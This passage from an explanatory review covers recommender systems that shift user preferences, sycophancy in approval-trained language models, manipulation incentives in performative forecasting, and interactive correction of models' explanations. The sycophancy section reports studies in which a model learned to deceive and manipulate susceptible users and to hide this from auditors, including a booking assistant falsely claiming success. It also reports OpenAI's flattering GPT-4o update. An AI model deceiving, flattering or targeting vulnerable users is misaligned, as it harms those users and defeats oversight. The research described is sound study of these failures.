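However, swapping did not work well in the researchers' simulation of a news site, where a recommender chose which type of article to put at the top. Seeing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of readers changed faster too, and typically only one type of reader was left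 after a few hundred steps.

The researchers built these reactions into the simulation, so it cannot show how much real news sites change their readers, but it does show that the choice of training method can increase the change. The outer loop caused more change than ordinary training when the recommender's accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was below that. A developer who tests an early, weak version could therefore miss the problem.

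### Estimating changes in preferences before deployment

In some recommenders the incentive to change people is easy to see. Large platforms increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Here the reward is engagement over weeks or months, and the system earns it even if people become more engaged because their preferences have changed.

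In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose checking, before a new recommender goes live, whether it would change people's preferences. They train a model on records of what the site showed people and what they chose. The model uses each person's history to estimate their current preferences and how these are likely to change. The site can then simulate how the same people would respond to the new recommender. The method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, because the records don't include the preferences themselves.

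Carroll and colleagues judge the result by valuing the items people choose against three sets of preferences: those they have at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the site had recommended items at random. A recommender that changes people a lot can score well on the first and badly on the other two. The researchers also trained recommenders to score well on all three at once, which penalises large changes. The table gives the results for simulated users.

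| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. Their eventual choices had slightly negative value when measured by their original preferences. The short-term recommender also shifted users in this direction, but less. Avoiding the incentive therefore reduces the change in preferences but doesn't eliminate it.

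The penalty cut the long-term recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, but the owners of a site that depends on advertising might not. The gains on the other two measures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers trained the recommender to raise those measures.

These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real site would not know. Estimates from the researchers' learned model still ranked the recommenders in the right order, but they overstated the value of the harmful long-term recommender. Measured by users' original preferences, its estimated value was 1.28, while its true value was −0.08. A site could use such estimates to choose between recommenders, but a rule that accepts any recommender with a positive score would have accepted the harmful one.

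The researchers also designed the simulation to reward changing users' preferences, by making users' choices less random in certain regions. Real preferences depend on beliefs about the world and many other things the simulation leaves out, so a learned model would need far more varied data to capture them.

### Which changes are illegitimate?

A perfect estimate of how people will change doesn't show whether the change is acceptable. Judging changes against people's original preferences would penalise a music site when a listener discovered jazz there and came to love it. Carroll and colleagues call this standard very crude and add the random recommender to allow for the way tastes develop naturally. Their ideal standard is how preferences would change if people could see and consider everything available, but nobody can observe that.

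Random recommendations are an imperfect substitute because they still reflect what the site hosts. If most of its political videos favour one party, a random selection will too. Both standards also ignore how a change came about. Someone may change their mind because of good evidence or because they saw the same false claim fifty times, and the two changes could look identical in the data. Asking people afterwards whether they welcome the change doesn't resolve this, since the recommender may have altered the values they judge it by.

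Carroll and colleagues therefore use their standards to flag changes for investigation, and accept that some will be harmless. Krueger and colleagues partly avoid the question by trying to remove the reward for changing people. They distinguish this from rewarding a system for keeping people as they are, which would discourage it from showing them a good argument. But a system with no incentive to change people can change them by accident, so a site would still need to measure the effects.

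### Language models trained on approval

Developers also train language models on people's reactions. In a common method, people compare or rate a model's responses, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which responses they will approve of. The developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses with higher predicted approval.

A model trained this way can gain approval without changing anyone's preferences, by telling people what they already want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy. Sycophancy may still change people's beliefs as a side effect, but the training would reward that change directly only if it also counted later ratings from the same people.

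In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. When harmful responses earned good ratings, the model learned to give them, including responses that deceived or manipulated the user. In one of the milder cases, a booking assistant claimed that a failed booking had succeeded, because the user could not see the error.

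When only 2% of users rewarded harmful responses, the model also learned to recognise those users from the conversation and target them, while behaving normally with everyone else. An auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of these users. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety training, or using another model to remove bad conversations from the data, helped in some settings but left subtler forms of the behaviour in others.

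Other language models played the users, and Williams and colleagues accept that these simulated users' ratings do not represent most people's. The descriptions of susceptible users also contained deliberate hints of gullibility or dependence, which would probably be harder to detect in real conversations. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted harm, but it does not estimate how often this happens in commercial systems.

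### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

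OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change had seemed beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company did not publish measurements of each change's effect, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

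Several checks failed to stop the release:

- **Tests on stored questions** mostly gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new model.
- **Expert testers** tried the model by hand, and some said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from the trial.

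The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update used as a reward. If training on ratings makes a model more flattering, the flattery will tend to raise its ratings in the trial and look like an improvement.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when other metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to consider an extra trial phase for volunteers.

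In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help, because people may come to regret advice that pleased them at first. But by Carroll and colleagues' reasoning, a model trained directly to maximise satisfaction over months could also gain from changing what satisfies people, whereas a model trained on approval of single responses can gain only from pleasing them as they are.

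*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of commercial chatbots, reports a similar problem with ratings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a model that predicted ratings came to score flattery higher. Users also tended not to rate clarifying questions, which favoured long answers. The developers stopped using these predictions as a direct reward and now use them only to help rank candidate responses.

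### How much people reward flattery

Ratings sometimes favour agreement only weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets of people's choices between responses. In HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, the chosen response was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of cases and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the response they prefer, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

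The averages don't show how the two groups differed when users made mistaken moral claims or misjudged a personal conflict. In those cases, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while the people in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that voters on an open website may pick what they personally like, whereas Community Alignment's instructions may encourage people to think about values. If so, a developer could reduce sycophancy by changing whom it asks and what it asks them to judge.

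The same researchers found that sycophancy can also arise after training. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) adds that earlier studies reached different conclusions about the role of training partly because of how they measured sycophancy. Many count how often a model changes its answer when a user contradicts it. That rate depends on how strongly the user's claim affects the model and on how firmly the model held its original answer, and the later stages of training mostly change the latter.

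Evidence from real use suggests that user ratings can miss serious harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, to find ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of even the most common type made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms got a thumbs-up more often than average.

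Approval was also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average where they had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, often because they said they regretted it. We would expect this if people give lower ratings for a harm only once they notice it. The comparison is limited because the ratings cover whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response.

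*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that flattery changes people's judgement. The researchers first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical model. Those who talked to the flattering one felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In all three of the study's experiments, people also trusted the flattering responses more and were more inclined to use the model again.

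The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the rate of endorsement may differ in newer models. The effect on people depends less on the model's age, because the researchers controlled whether the responses were flattering. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites another experiment in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and led them to rate their own intelligence higher. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that more agreement does not always lead to more trust or better results, and recommends measuring how much people like an assistant separately from what they think or produce after using it.

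Together, these studies make a feedback loop plausible. People often reward agreement, training can make models more agreeable, and agreeable models can make people surer that they are right. None of the studies retrained a model on ratings from the people it had influenced, so the strength of the full loop is unknown.

### Why rewarding accuracy is not enough

Rewarding a system for accuracy instead of approval would remove the incentive to flatter, but it can still reward the system for influencing people. A scoring rule gives a forecaster points based on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared error is proper. For example, if the chance of rain is 30%, a forecast of 30% has the lowest expected error. The usual proof assumes that the forecast cannot affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts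 and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens without it. Suppose a newspaper's AI system forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Let p be the published forecast and q the real chance once readers have seen it:

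q = 0.20 + 0.25 × (p − 0.20)

A forecast of 20% is honest because it comes true: if p is 20%, so is q. The expected squared error is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

As in the coin example, the expected error is the loss from a wrong forecast plus the loss from randomness, which shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. The honest forecast has an expected error of 0.160. A forecast of 5% lowers the real chance to about 16%, and although it is wrong by 11 percentage points, its expected error is only 0.149. The scoring rule therefore rewards the system for making the bank look safer than it is.

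In this case the false forecast calms depositors, but the same rule can also favour a false forecast that alarms them. If the honest forecast were 80%, the best-scoring one would be 95%, and publishing it would raise the real chance of a run to about 84%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule avoids this problem in every case. For events with two possible outcomes, a rule can be designed to bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the real chance as desired, if the forecast's maximum influence on the event is known. But such a rule penalises errors very unevenly. One that kept the newspaper's forecast within one percentage point of the real chance would penalise a small error near 67% about 65 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. If the forecast had twice as much influence, the ratio would be about 4,000. A system trained this way might learn to be accurate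 only where the penalties are high. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the real chances.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model for two-outcome events and describes a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

Another option is to choose each forecast as if the outcomes were already fixed, as ordinary retraining does. This removes the reward for influence, but the forecast may settle at an undesirable value. In another of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a published forecast of a bank run matches the real chance of a run at 10%, 60% and 90%. A system that keeps updating its forecast to match the real chance ends up at 10% if it starts at 55%, and at 90% if it starts at 65%. The starting point therefore determines whether the newspaper's forecast helps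 to calm depositors or to cause a run.

### Making forecasters compete

A decision maker can avoid some of these problems by asking what would happen under each possible action, as in the earlier suggestion that a bank's model should predict default at a given interest rate. But if the decision maker uses the forecasts to choose an action, the forecaster can still gain by steering that choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes removing this incentive by making two or more forecasters compete.

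Suppose a regulator consults a single forecaster before choosing one of two plans to rescue a bank. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens, so scores closer to zero are better. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the regulator picks plan A and the expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives plan A a 20% chance, the regulator picks plan B and the expected score rises to −0.56, because plan B's likely failure is easier to predict.

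If there is a second forecaster, each one receives its own score minus the other's. For each plan, the regulator believes the forecast that predicts the better outcome. In the table, both forecasters are honest about plan B.

| First forecast for plan A | Second forecast for plan A | Plan chosen | First forecaster's net score | Second forecaster's net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | A | 0 | 0 |
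| 20% | 50% | A | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| 20% | 20% | B | 0 | 0 |

A switch to the more predictable plan now helps both forecasters equally, so neither gains from causing it. If both understate plan A's chances, either can gain 0.22 by reporting them truthfully. A forecaster who exaggerated plan B's chances to 60% would persuade the regulator to choose it, but would then lose 0.25 on average to an honest rival. Hudson proves that the regulator picks the better plan in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no forecaster can gain by changing its own forecasts while the other's stay the same. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of direct competition can guarantee this result.

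Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let the models exploit their forecasts' effect on decisions during training. A model trained without competition became very accurate about the actions it steered people towards but less accurate overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, accuracy and results both kept improving. Competition also removed most of the manipulation from a model that had already learned it.

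The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but real forecasters have different information and make mistakes. If their errors are small, the regulator's hopeful rule should still lead to a nearly optimal choice. The simulation worked when forecasts differed slightly, but Hudson leaves a general proof for later work.

Collusion is a more serious concern. In the table, two forecasters who both lie score the same as two who are both honest. The scheme relies on one of them telling the truth to gain points, but forecasters who both want plan B would have a reason to keep lying. Two copies of the same AI system might also behave alike without agreeing to.

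The regulator also has to describe the plans in enough detail, because if "plan A" leaves important choices open, a forecast can still influence how staff carry it out. Hudson shows that the regulator can search a long list of detailed options by repeatedly halving it, so 1,000 options need only about ten comparisons. Forecasts for rejected plans remain less reliable, because nobody finds out whether they were right.

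Even with detailed plans, the method covers only the influence that forecasts have through the regulator's decision. If depositors also read the forecasts, they may withdraw their money whichever plan the regulator chooses. The regulator would have to keep the forecasts private or treat publishing them as part of the plan.

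## How people correct a model's explanations

Suppose a school district trains a model to predict which pupils will drop out, using the number of times each pupil has seen a counsellor as one feature. For years, the district sent pupils to a counsellor when an earlier model gave them a high score. Pupils with many visits drop out more often than average, largely because the earlier model picked out pupils who were already at risk. By using the visit count, the new model therefore indirectly uses the old model's scores.

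This can keep a warning going after its cause has passed. Suppose the new model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. It gives the visit count a weight of 1.5 per standard deviation, a measure of how widely the counts vary between pupils. If a pupil has a predicted risk of 20%, the district responds by adding one standard deviation of visits, and nothing else about the pupil changes, the next prediction will be 53%.

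Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not a sound reason for it. The shortcut will not show up in the model's error rate as long as visits follow scores. But someone who knows how the district assigns visits might spot it in an explanation, as in the earlier example of the loan officer.

### The correction loop

Explanatory interactive learning gives that person a way to change the model. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, set out the procedure:

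1. The computer trains a model on the cases whose outcomes are known.
2. It chooses another case, usually one about which the model is uncertain.
3. It shows a person the model's prediction and an explanation of it.
4. The person confirms the prediction or gives the right answer, and marks any feature that should not have counted.
5. The computer adds the answer and the correction to the training data and retrains the model.
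6. The cycle repeats until the model is good enough or the person's time runs out.

Teso and Kersting generate explanations with LIME, a method that alters a case in many small ways, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The largest weights in the formula indicate which features mattered most for that case. These explanations can be arbitrary early in training, so Teso and Kersting suggest hiding them for the first few rounds.

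People were correcting models' explanations before this procedure had a name. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes a 2016 experiment in which online workers read explanations of ten predictions by a program that sorted messages by topic. The workers marked words that should not have affected the predictions, and the researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the program. The program performed better on new text after each of three rounds.

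A review can have three outcomes:

- **Right for the right reasons.** The model predicted that a pupil would drop out, mainly because of long absences, and the pupil did. The reviewer has nothing to correct.
- **Wrong for the wrong reasons.** The prediction was wrong, so the reviewer gives the right answer. Teso and Kersting assume that the explanation must be wrong too, but do not ask the reviewer to correct it.
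- **Right for the wrong reasons.** The pupil dropped out as predicted, but the explanation puts the visit count first. The reviewer marks the visit count as irrelevant.

When a model makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons, ordinary retraining reinforces the error. Suppose a model correctly predicts that someone will drop out, but wrongly bases the prediction on their visits. The case counts as a success, and adding it to the data strengthens the link between visits and dropping out. Only a correction to the explanation adds new information, because the prediction already matched the outcome.

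The procedure suits photographs better than predictions about people. Anyone can see whether a picture shows a dog or a wolf, but a counsellor can't know whether a current pupil will drop out. The district would have to review former pupils, or collect corrections now and add the outcomes later. A single prediction of risk is also hard to call wrong. Of the pupils with a true risk of 80%, one in five will graduate, but their graduating doesn't make the reasons for the prediction unsound.

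### Adding counterexamples

Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, turns each correction into extra training cases. It copies the case, changes the feature the person marked and keeps the label. The new values can be random or come from other cases with the same label.

Suppose a pupil with eight counsellor visits dropped out, and the reviewer marks the visit count as irrelevant. CAIPI might add three copies of this pupil's record with zero, three and twelve visits, all labelled as dropouts. After many such corrections, the data contain dropouts at every number of visits, so the count is less useful for predicting who will leave. The retrained model gives more weight to features that stayed the same across the copies, such as absences and grades.

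The method works with any kind of model, because it changes only the data. But the copies can also distort the data by overrepresenting dropouts. If 100 of 1,000 pupils dropped out and the reviewer corrects 50 of those cases, adding three copies of each, the training data will contain 250 dropouts among 1,150 records. The average predicted risk could rise from 10% to about 22%. To prevent this, the district can count each corrected record and each of its copies as a quarter of a pupil.

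Each copy also implies something nobody observed, that the pupil would have dropped out with no visits, or with twelve. If counselling helps pupils stay at school, some of these implications are false.

### Penalising a bad reason

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, change the loss instead of the data. For each case, a person marks the features that should be irrelevant, and the training adds a penalty if small changes in those features would alter the prediction:

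Loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. The full formula also has a standard term that keeps the model's parameters small.

For a model with two possible outcomes, let p be the predicted chance of dropping out. The penalty is the square of the slope of log p + log(1 − p) as the marked feature changes. In a logistic regression that gives the feature a weight of w, the first logarithm has a slope of (1 − p)w and the second a slope of −pw, so together they give:

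Penalty = ((1 − 2p) × w)²

Suppose a model gives the visit count a weight of 1.5 and predicts a 0.9 probability of dropping out for a pupil who does drop out. The penalty is (0.8 × 1.5)², or 1.44. The prediction loss is only 0.105, the negative logarithm of 0.9, because the prediction was nearly right, so ordinary training could improve it very little. With the penalty, training can reduce the total loss by shifting weight from visits to other features. If it halves the weight on visits and the other features keep the prediction at 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.36.

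The table shows how the two parts of the loss vary with the prediction when the weight is 1.5 and the pupil drops out.

| Predicted chance of dropping out | Prediction loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 2.16 |

The penalty is zero when the prediction is 0.5, however much the model relies on visits. This does little harm in a logistic regression, because the model uses the same weight on visits for every pupil, and the penalty on confident predictions will shrink it. A neural network can use a feature differently for different pupils, so it could keep relying on visits for those near 0.5. If the district offers help to everyone above 0.5, the visit count could decide whether these pupils are offered help.

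Other versions of the penalty avoid this gap. Ross and colleagues also tried using only the logarithm of the predicted outcome's probability, which worked about as well but gave slightly less stable results. In this example, that penalty is 0.56 when the predicted probability is 0.5 but only 0.02 when it is 0.9, so it barely affects confident predictions. A penalty on the slope of the log-odds, log p − log(1 − p), would be 2.25 at every predicted probability.

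The table also shows why λ should not be too large. With λ = 1, the total loss is 1.545 at a prediction of 0.9 and 0.601 at 0.6, so training could lower the loss by making the model less certain, without changing the weight on visits. With λ = 0.073, which makes the two parts equal at 0.9, the totals are 0.21 and 0.52, so making the model less certain in this way would raise the loss. Ross and colleagues likewise advise raising λ until the two parts are of similar size, and found that a model did no better than guessing when λ was far too high. They warn against choosing λ by accuracy on held-out training data, because those data contain the same shortcut.

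The penalty is more useful when a feature is a bad reason for a prediction only in some cases, since a district that distrusts the visit count everywhere could delete it. A visit that a pupil asked for may be a real sign of trouble, while a visit that followed a high score mostly repeats the score. A logistic regression gives the count a single weight, so it can't treat the two kinds of visit differently. With that model, the district would do better to split the count into two features and delete the one for visits that followed a high score.

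Deleting or penalising a feature does not stop a model from using other features that nobody has marked. If high scores also led to meetings with parents, the model could use the number of meetings instead of the visit count. Ross and colleagues use this kind of redundancy when nobody knows in advance which reasons are bad. They train one model, train another with a penalty on the features the first relied on most, and repeat until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert can then compare several accurate models that work for different reasons and choose the most sensible.

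### Features, concepts, rules and examples

The table compares marking features with three other ways to correct a model. It draws largely on *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, a survey by Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022).

| What the person corrects | Example | Effort | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Marks the visit count as irrelevant for a pupil | Small for each case, but there may be many cases | Tables and texts in which each column or word has a clear meaning |
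| Concepts | Tells a model that scans essays to use "plans to leave" but not "writes informally" | Large at first, because the model has to be built around concepts that people understand | Images and other data in which single inputs mean little |
| Rules | Deletes the condition "more than five visits" from a rule for flagging pupils | One edit covers many cases, but edits can conflict | Tables, and organisations with explicit policies |
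| Examples | Finds that an influential "dropout" in the old records had only changed schools | The person has to check old cases as well as new ones | Data with wrong labels |

Features can be ambiguous in images. Teso and colleagues point out that an explanation highlighting a red sports car doesn't show whether the model used the colour, the type of car or just the presence of a car. Concepts remove this ambiguity. The visit count already has a clear meaning, so the district would gain little from using concepts.

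Rules make the consequences of an edit easier to foresee. One method in the survey applies an expert's edits on top of the existing model, changing its outputs without retraining. This works as a temporary fix, but the results get worse as the edits move further from what the model learned. Another method generates artificial cases that follow the edited rules and retrains the model on them, which allows larger changes. *Editable XAI* (2026) lets people edit rules together with an AI system. Participants estimated the system's predictions before and after seeing its rules.

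Correcting examples helps when a model relies on sensible features but has learned from wrong records, a problem the other three don't address. If the district codes pupils who move away as dropouts, a reviewer can find the mislabelled records by checking which past pupils most influenced a doubtful prediction, and then correct the old label, the new one or both.

The effort also depends on how much of the model an explanation covers. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that explanations of single predictions take a lot of reading, while explanations of a whole model can hide details. One tool that summarised a whole text model helped people fix an obvious gender bias in a detector of abusive language, but it helped less with subtler faults. People may not have to mark every case. On artificial images, Ross and colleagues could switch a network from one rule to another with 50 marked images,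 or 0.2% of the data, if every training batch included some of them, but needed about 1,000 otherwise.

Theoretical results confirm that naming a feature can teach a model far more than giving the right answer alone. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) analyses a setting in which the learner justifies each prediction with an earlier case. For example, it might label a horse as a zebra and point to a zebra it has seen before. The teacher then replies that the animal is a horse and that, unlike the zebra, it has no stripes.

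Bar Oz and colleagues define a dimension for each problem of this kind, equal to the number of mistakes the best non-random method makes in the worst case. Suppose the pupils who need help fall into five groups, each defined by up to three features, and nobody else needs it. The dimension is then at most 5 × 3, so the learner need make at most 15 mistakes. They also construct a problem in which a learner with feature feedback need make only one mistake, while a learner that is told only the right answers can be forced to make mistakes without limit.

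These guarantees require a teacher who is always consistent. If the teacher sometimes errs, the learner may not approach the performance of the best available rule even when the dimension is small, although it does on some problems. The teacher also responds only to wrong predictions, so the theory does not cover a model that is right for the wrong reasons.

### Tests with known shortcuts

Most experiments begin with a shortcut that the researchers already know about. Ross and colleagues created one by combining tumour measurements with unrelated flower measurements, so that each type of tumour always appeared with the same species of flower. A small neural network classified 92% of new cases correctly, but only 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they trained the network with a penalty for relying on those measurements, its accuracy was almost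 the same with and without them.

In the best-known scientific example, the shortcut was accidental. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues trained networks to recognise a fungal disease in discs cut from sugar beet leaves (*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, 2020). One network, trained on images that recorded many wavelengths of light, reached 99% accuracy, averaged over healthy and diseased leaves, but its explanations showed that it identified diseased leaves from the gel under the discs. A biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason, so the researchers retrained the network with a penalty for relying on anything outside the leaf.

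The team had no images without the telltale gel, so they replaced the background in the test images with average values. The table lists the results with those of the team's other tests.

| Task and shortcut | Accuracy with the shortcut present, before and after correction | Accuracy with the shortcut disabled, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased leaves; gel replaced by the average background | 99% → 95% | 81% → 87% |
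| Diseased leaves; gel replaced by the average of whole images | 99% → 95% | 50% → 82% |
| Items of clothing; a grey square whose shade matched the label in training | 97% → 89–93% | 48% → 82–85% |
| Animals and buses; a text label on the horse photographs | 78% → 73% | Not tested |

The researchers compared the two ways of using a correction, counterexamples and the penalty, on the clothing images. One counterexample per image raised accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same as the penalty. The corrections were simulated and always complete. With ordinary colour photographs of the leaves, the penalty never fully stopped the network from using the background, because colour alone gave it less information about the leaf itself.

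In each of these tests, correction lowered accuracy where the shortcut still worked. A developer who judged the models on the usual test data would have kept the uncorrected one. The danger is greater in a feedback loop, because the system keeps producing the shortcut. As long as high scores lead to counsellor visits, each new year of records will favour the model that uses the visit count. To see the benefit of a correction, the district needs to test the models on pupils whose visits did not depend on a score, such as those in a holdout set.

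### Mixed results in a 2026 study

A more recent test gives less encouraging results. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) used 1,830 photographs, each of one person, half labelled male and half female. The network often relied on the surroundings instead of the person. The researchers tried CAIPI, the penalty and a combination of the two in 22 configurations, using existing outlines of the people in place of human feedback.

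They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the area the network relied on overlapped with the outline of the person. The table shows the uncorrected network and four of the configurations.

| Correction | Cases chosen for correction | Accuracy | Overlap with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% | 0.32 |
| CAIPI, one copy | Uncertain | 75.4% | 0.34 |
| CAIPI, five copies | Confident and correct | 66.1% | 0.50 |
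| Penalty | Confident and correct | 72.4% | 0.36 |
| CAIPI with one copy, plus penalty | Confident and correct | 74.9% | 0.46 |

Accuracy fell in 20 of the 22 configurations. The best result beat the uncorrected network by less than one percentage point, or about two of the 257 test images. The combined method in the last row is more promising because it greatly improved the network's focus without reducing accuracy, but when a result is picked as the best of 22, some of its advantage is likely to be luck.

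Corrections usually improved the network's focus more when the researchers chose cases that it had classified correctly and confidently. This is the opposite of the usual advice to ask people about uncertain cases, but it makes sense if the aim is to find predictions that are right for the wrong reasons. For the penalty, the formula may also be part of the reason, because it has almost no effect on predictions near 0.5.

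Satriani and colleagues report that correction made the network's errors fairer, with women's share of them falling from 53.8% without correction to 52% after CAIPI with five copies. But errors rose for both sexes, and misclassified women went from 13.7% of all test images to 17.6%. The outlines also included clothing, so the corrections could not steer the network away from relying on it.

### Correcting a program instead of a network

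People can correct a model more directly when its explanation is the model itself. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) asked 20 competitive footballers to teach a system a tactic, such as luring a defender away from a teammate. Each player wore a headset, acted out the tactic among simulated players and described it aloud. An AI model turned the recording into a program, which the system displayed as a flow chart and then acted out. The player could point to a step, say what was wrong and have the program rewritten.

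Most players gave one round of feedback. Completeness, the share of a player's own flow chart that the program reproduced, rose by an average of 16.7 percentage points among the 12 players compared. Players scored correctness by watching the program and filling in a checklist. It rose by 6.9 points among 18 players, but this difference could be due to chance.

Seven of the 20 saw no improvement on either measure. Some programs stopped because a condition never came true, and the system did not show which condition. Two players wanted a curved run, but the system had commands only for direct routes. In other cases the rewriting removed things the player had taught earlier. One player ended the feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", and the system cut the program short.

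The study shows that people without programming experience can improve a system by correcting it. It could not measure how much the explanations contributed, because no group gave another demonstration without seeing what the system had learned. The program also differs from a dropout model because it describes how a player should act rather than predicting what people will do.

### Corrections to predictions about people

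Very little of the evidence concerns records of human behaviour. Of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed, 13 included text classification, such as sorting e-mail or detecting spam. The other two dealt with answering questions about tables or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Four of the studies used simulated human feedback.

The closest evidence comes from lending. *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) describes two studies in which members of the public reviewed decisions by a model trained on a large set of loan records. Participants had 20 minutes to mark decisions as unfair and change how much each feature counted. The 58 people in the first study did not see the effect of their feedback. The 66 in the second saw the model retrain after each response and could undo their latest change.

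The researchers treated unfair decisions as wrong labels and reversed them, then trained a model on everyone's combined feedback. The table shows the model's accuracy and, for three characteristics, the lowest group's approval rate divided by the highest group's. A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates.

| | Study 1: before | Unfair marks | Marks and feature weights | Study 2: before | Unfair marks | Marks and feature weights |
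|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0% | 65.5% | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The first study found small gains in equality for a small loss of accuracy, but corrections to the explanation added no clear benefit. In the second, approval rates by age became less equal, especially when the researchers used the feature weights as well as the marks. An earlier study, *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022), found that people's changes to feature weights made a model fairer, but it used a single measure of fairness.

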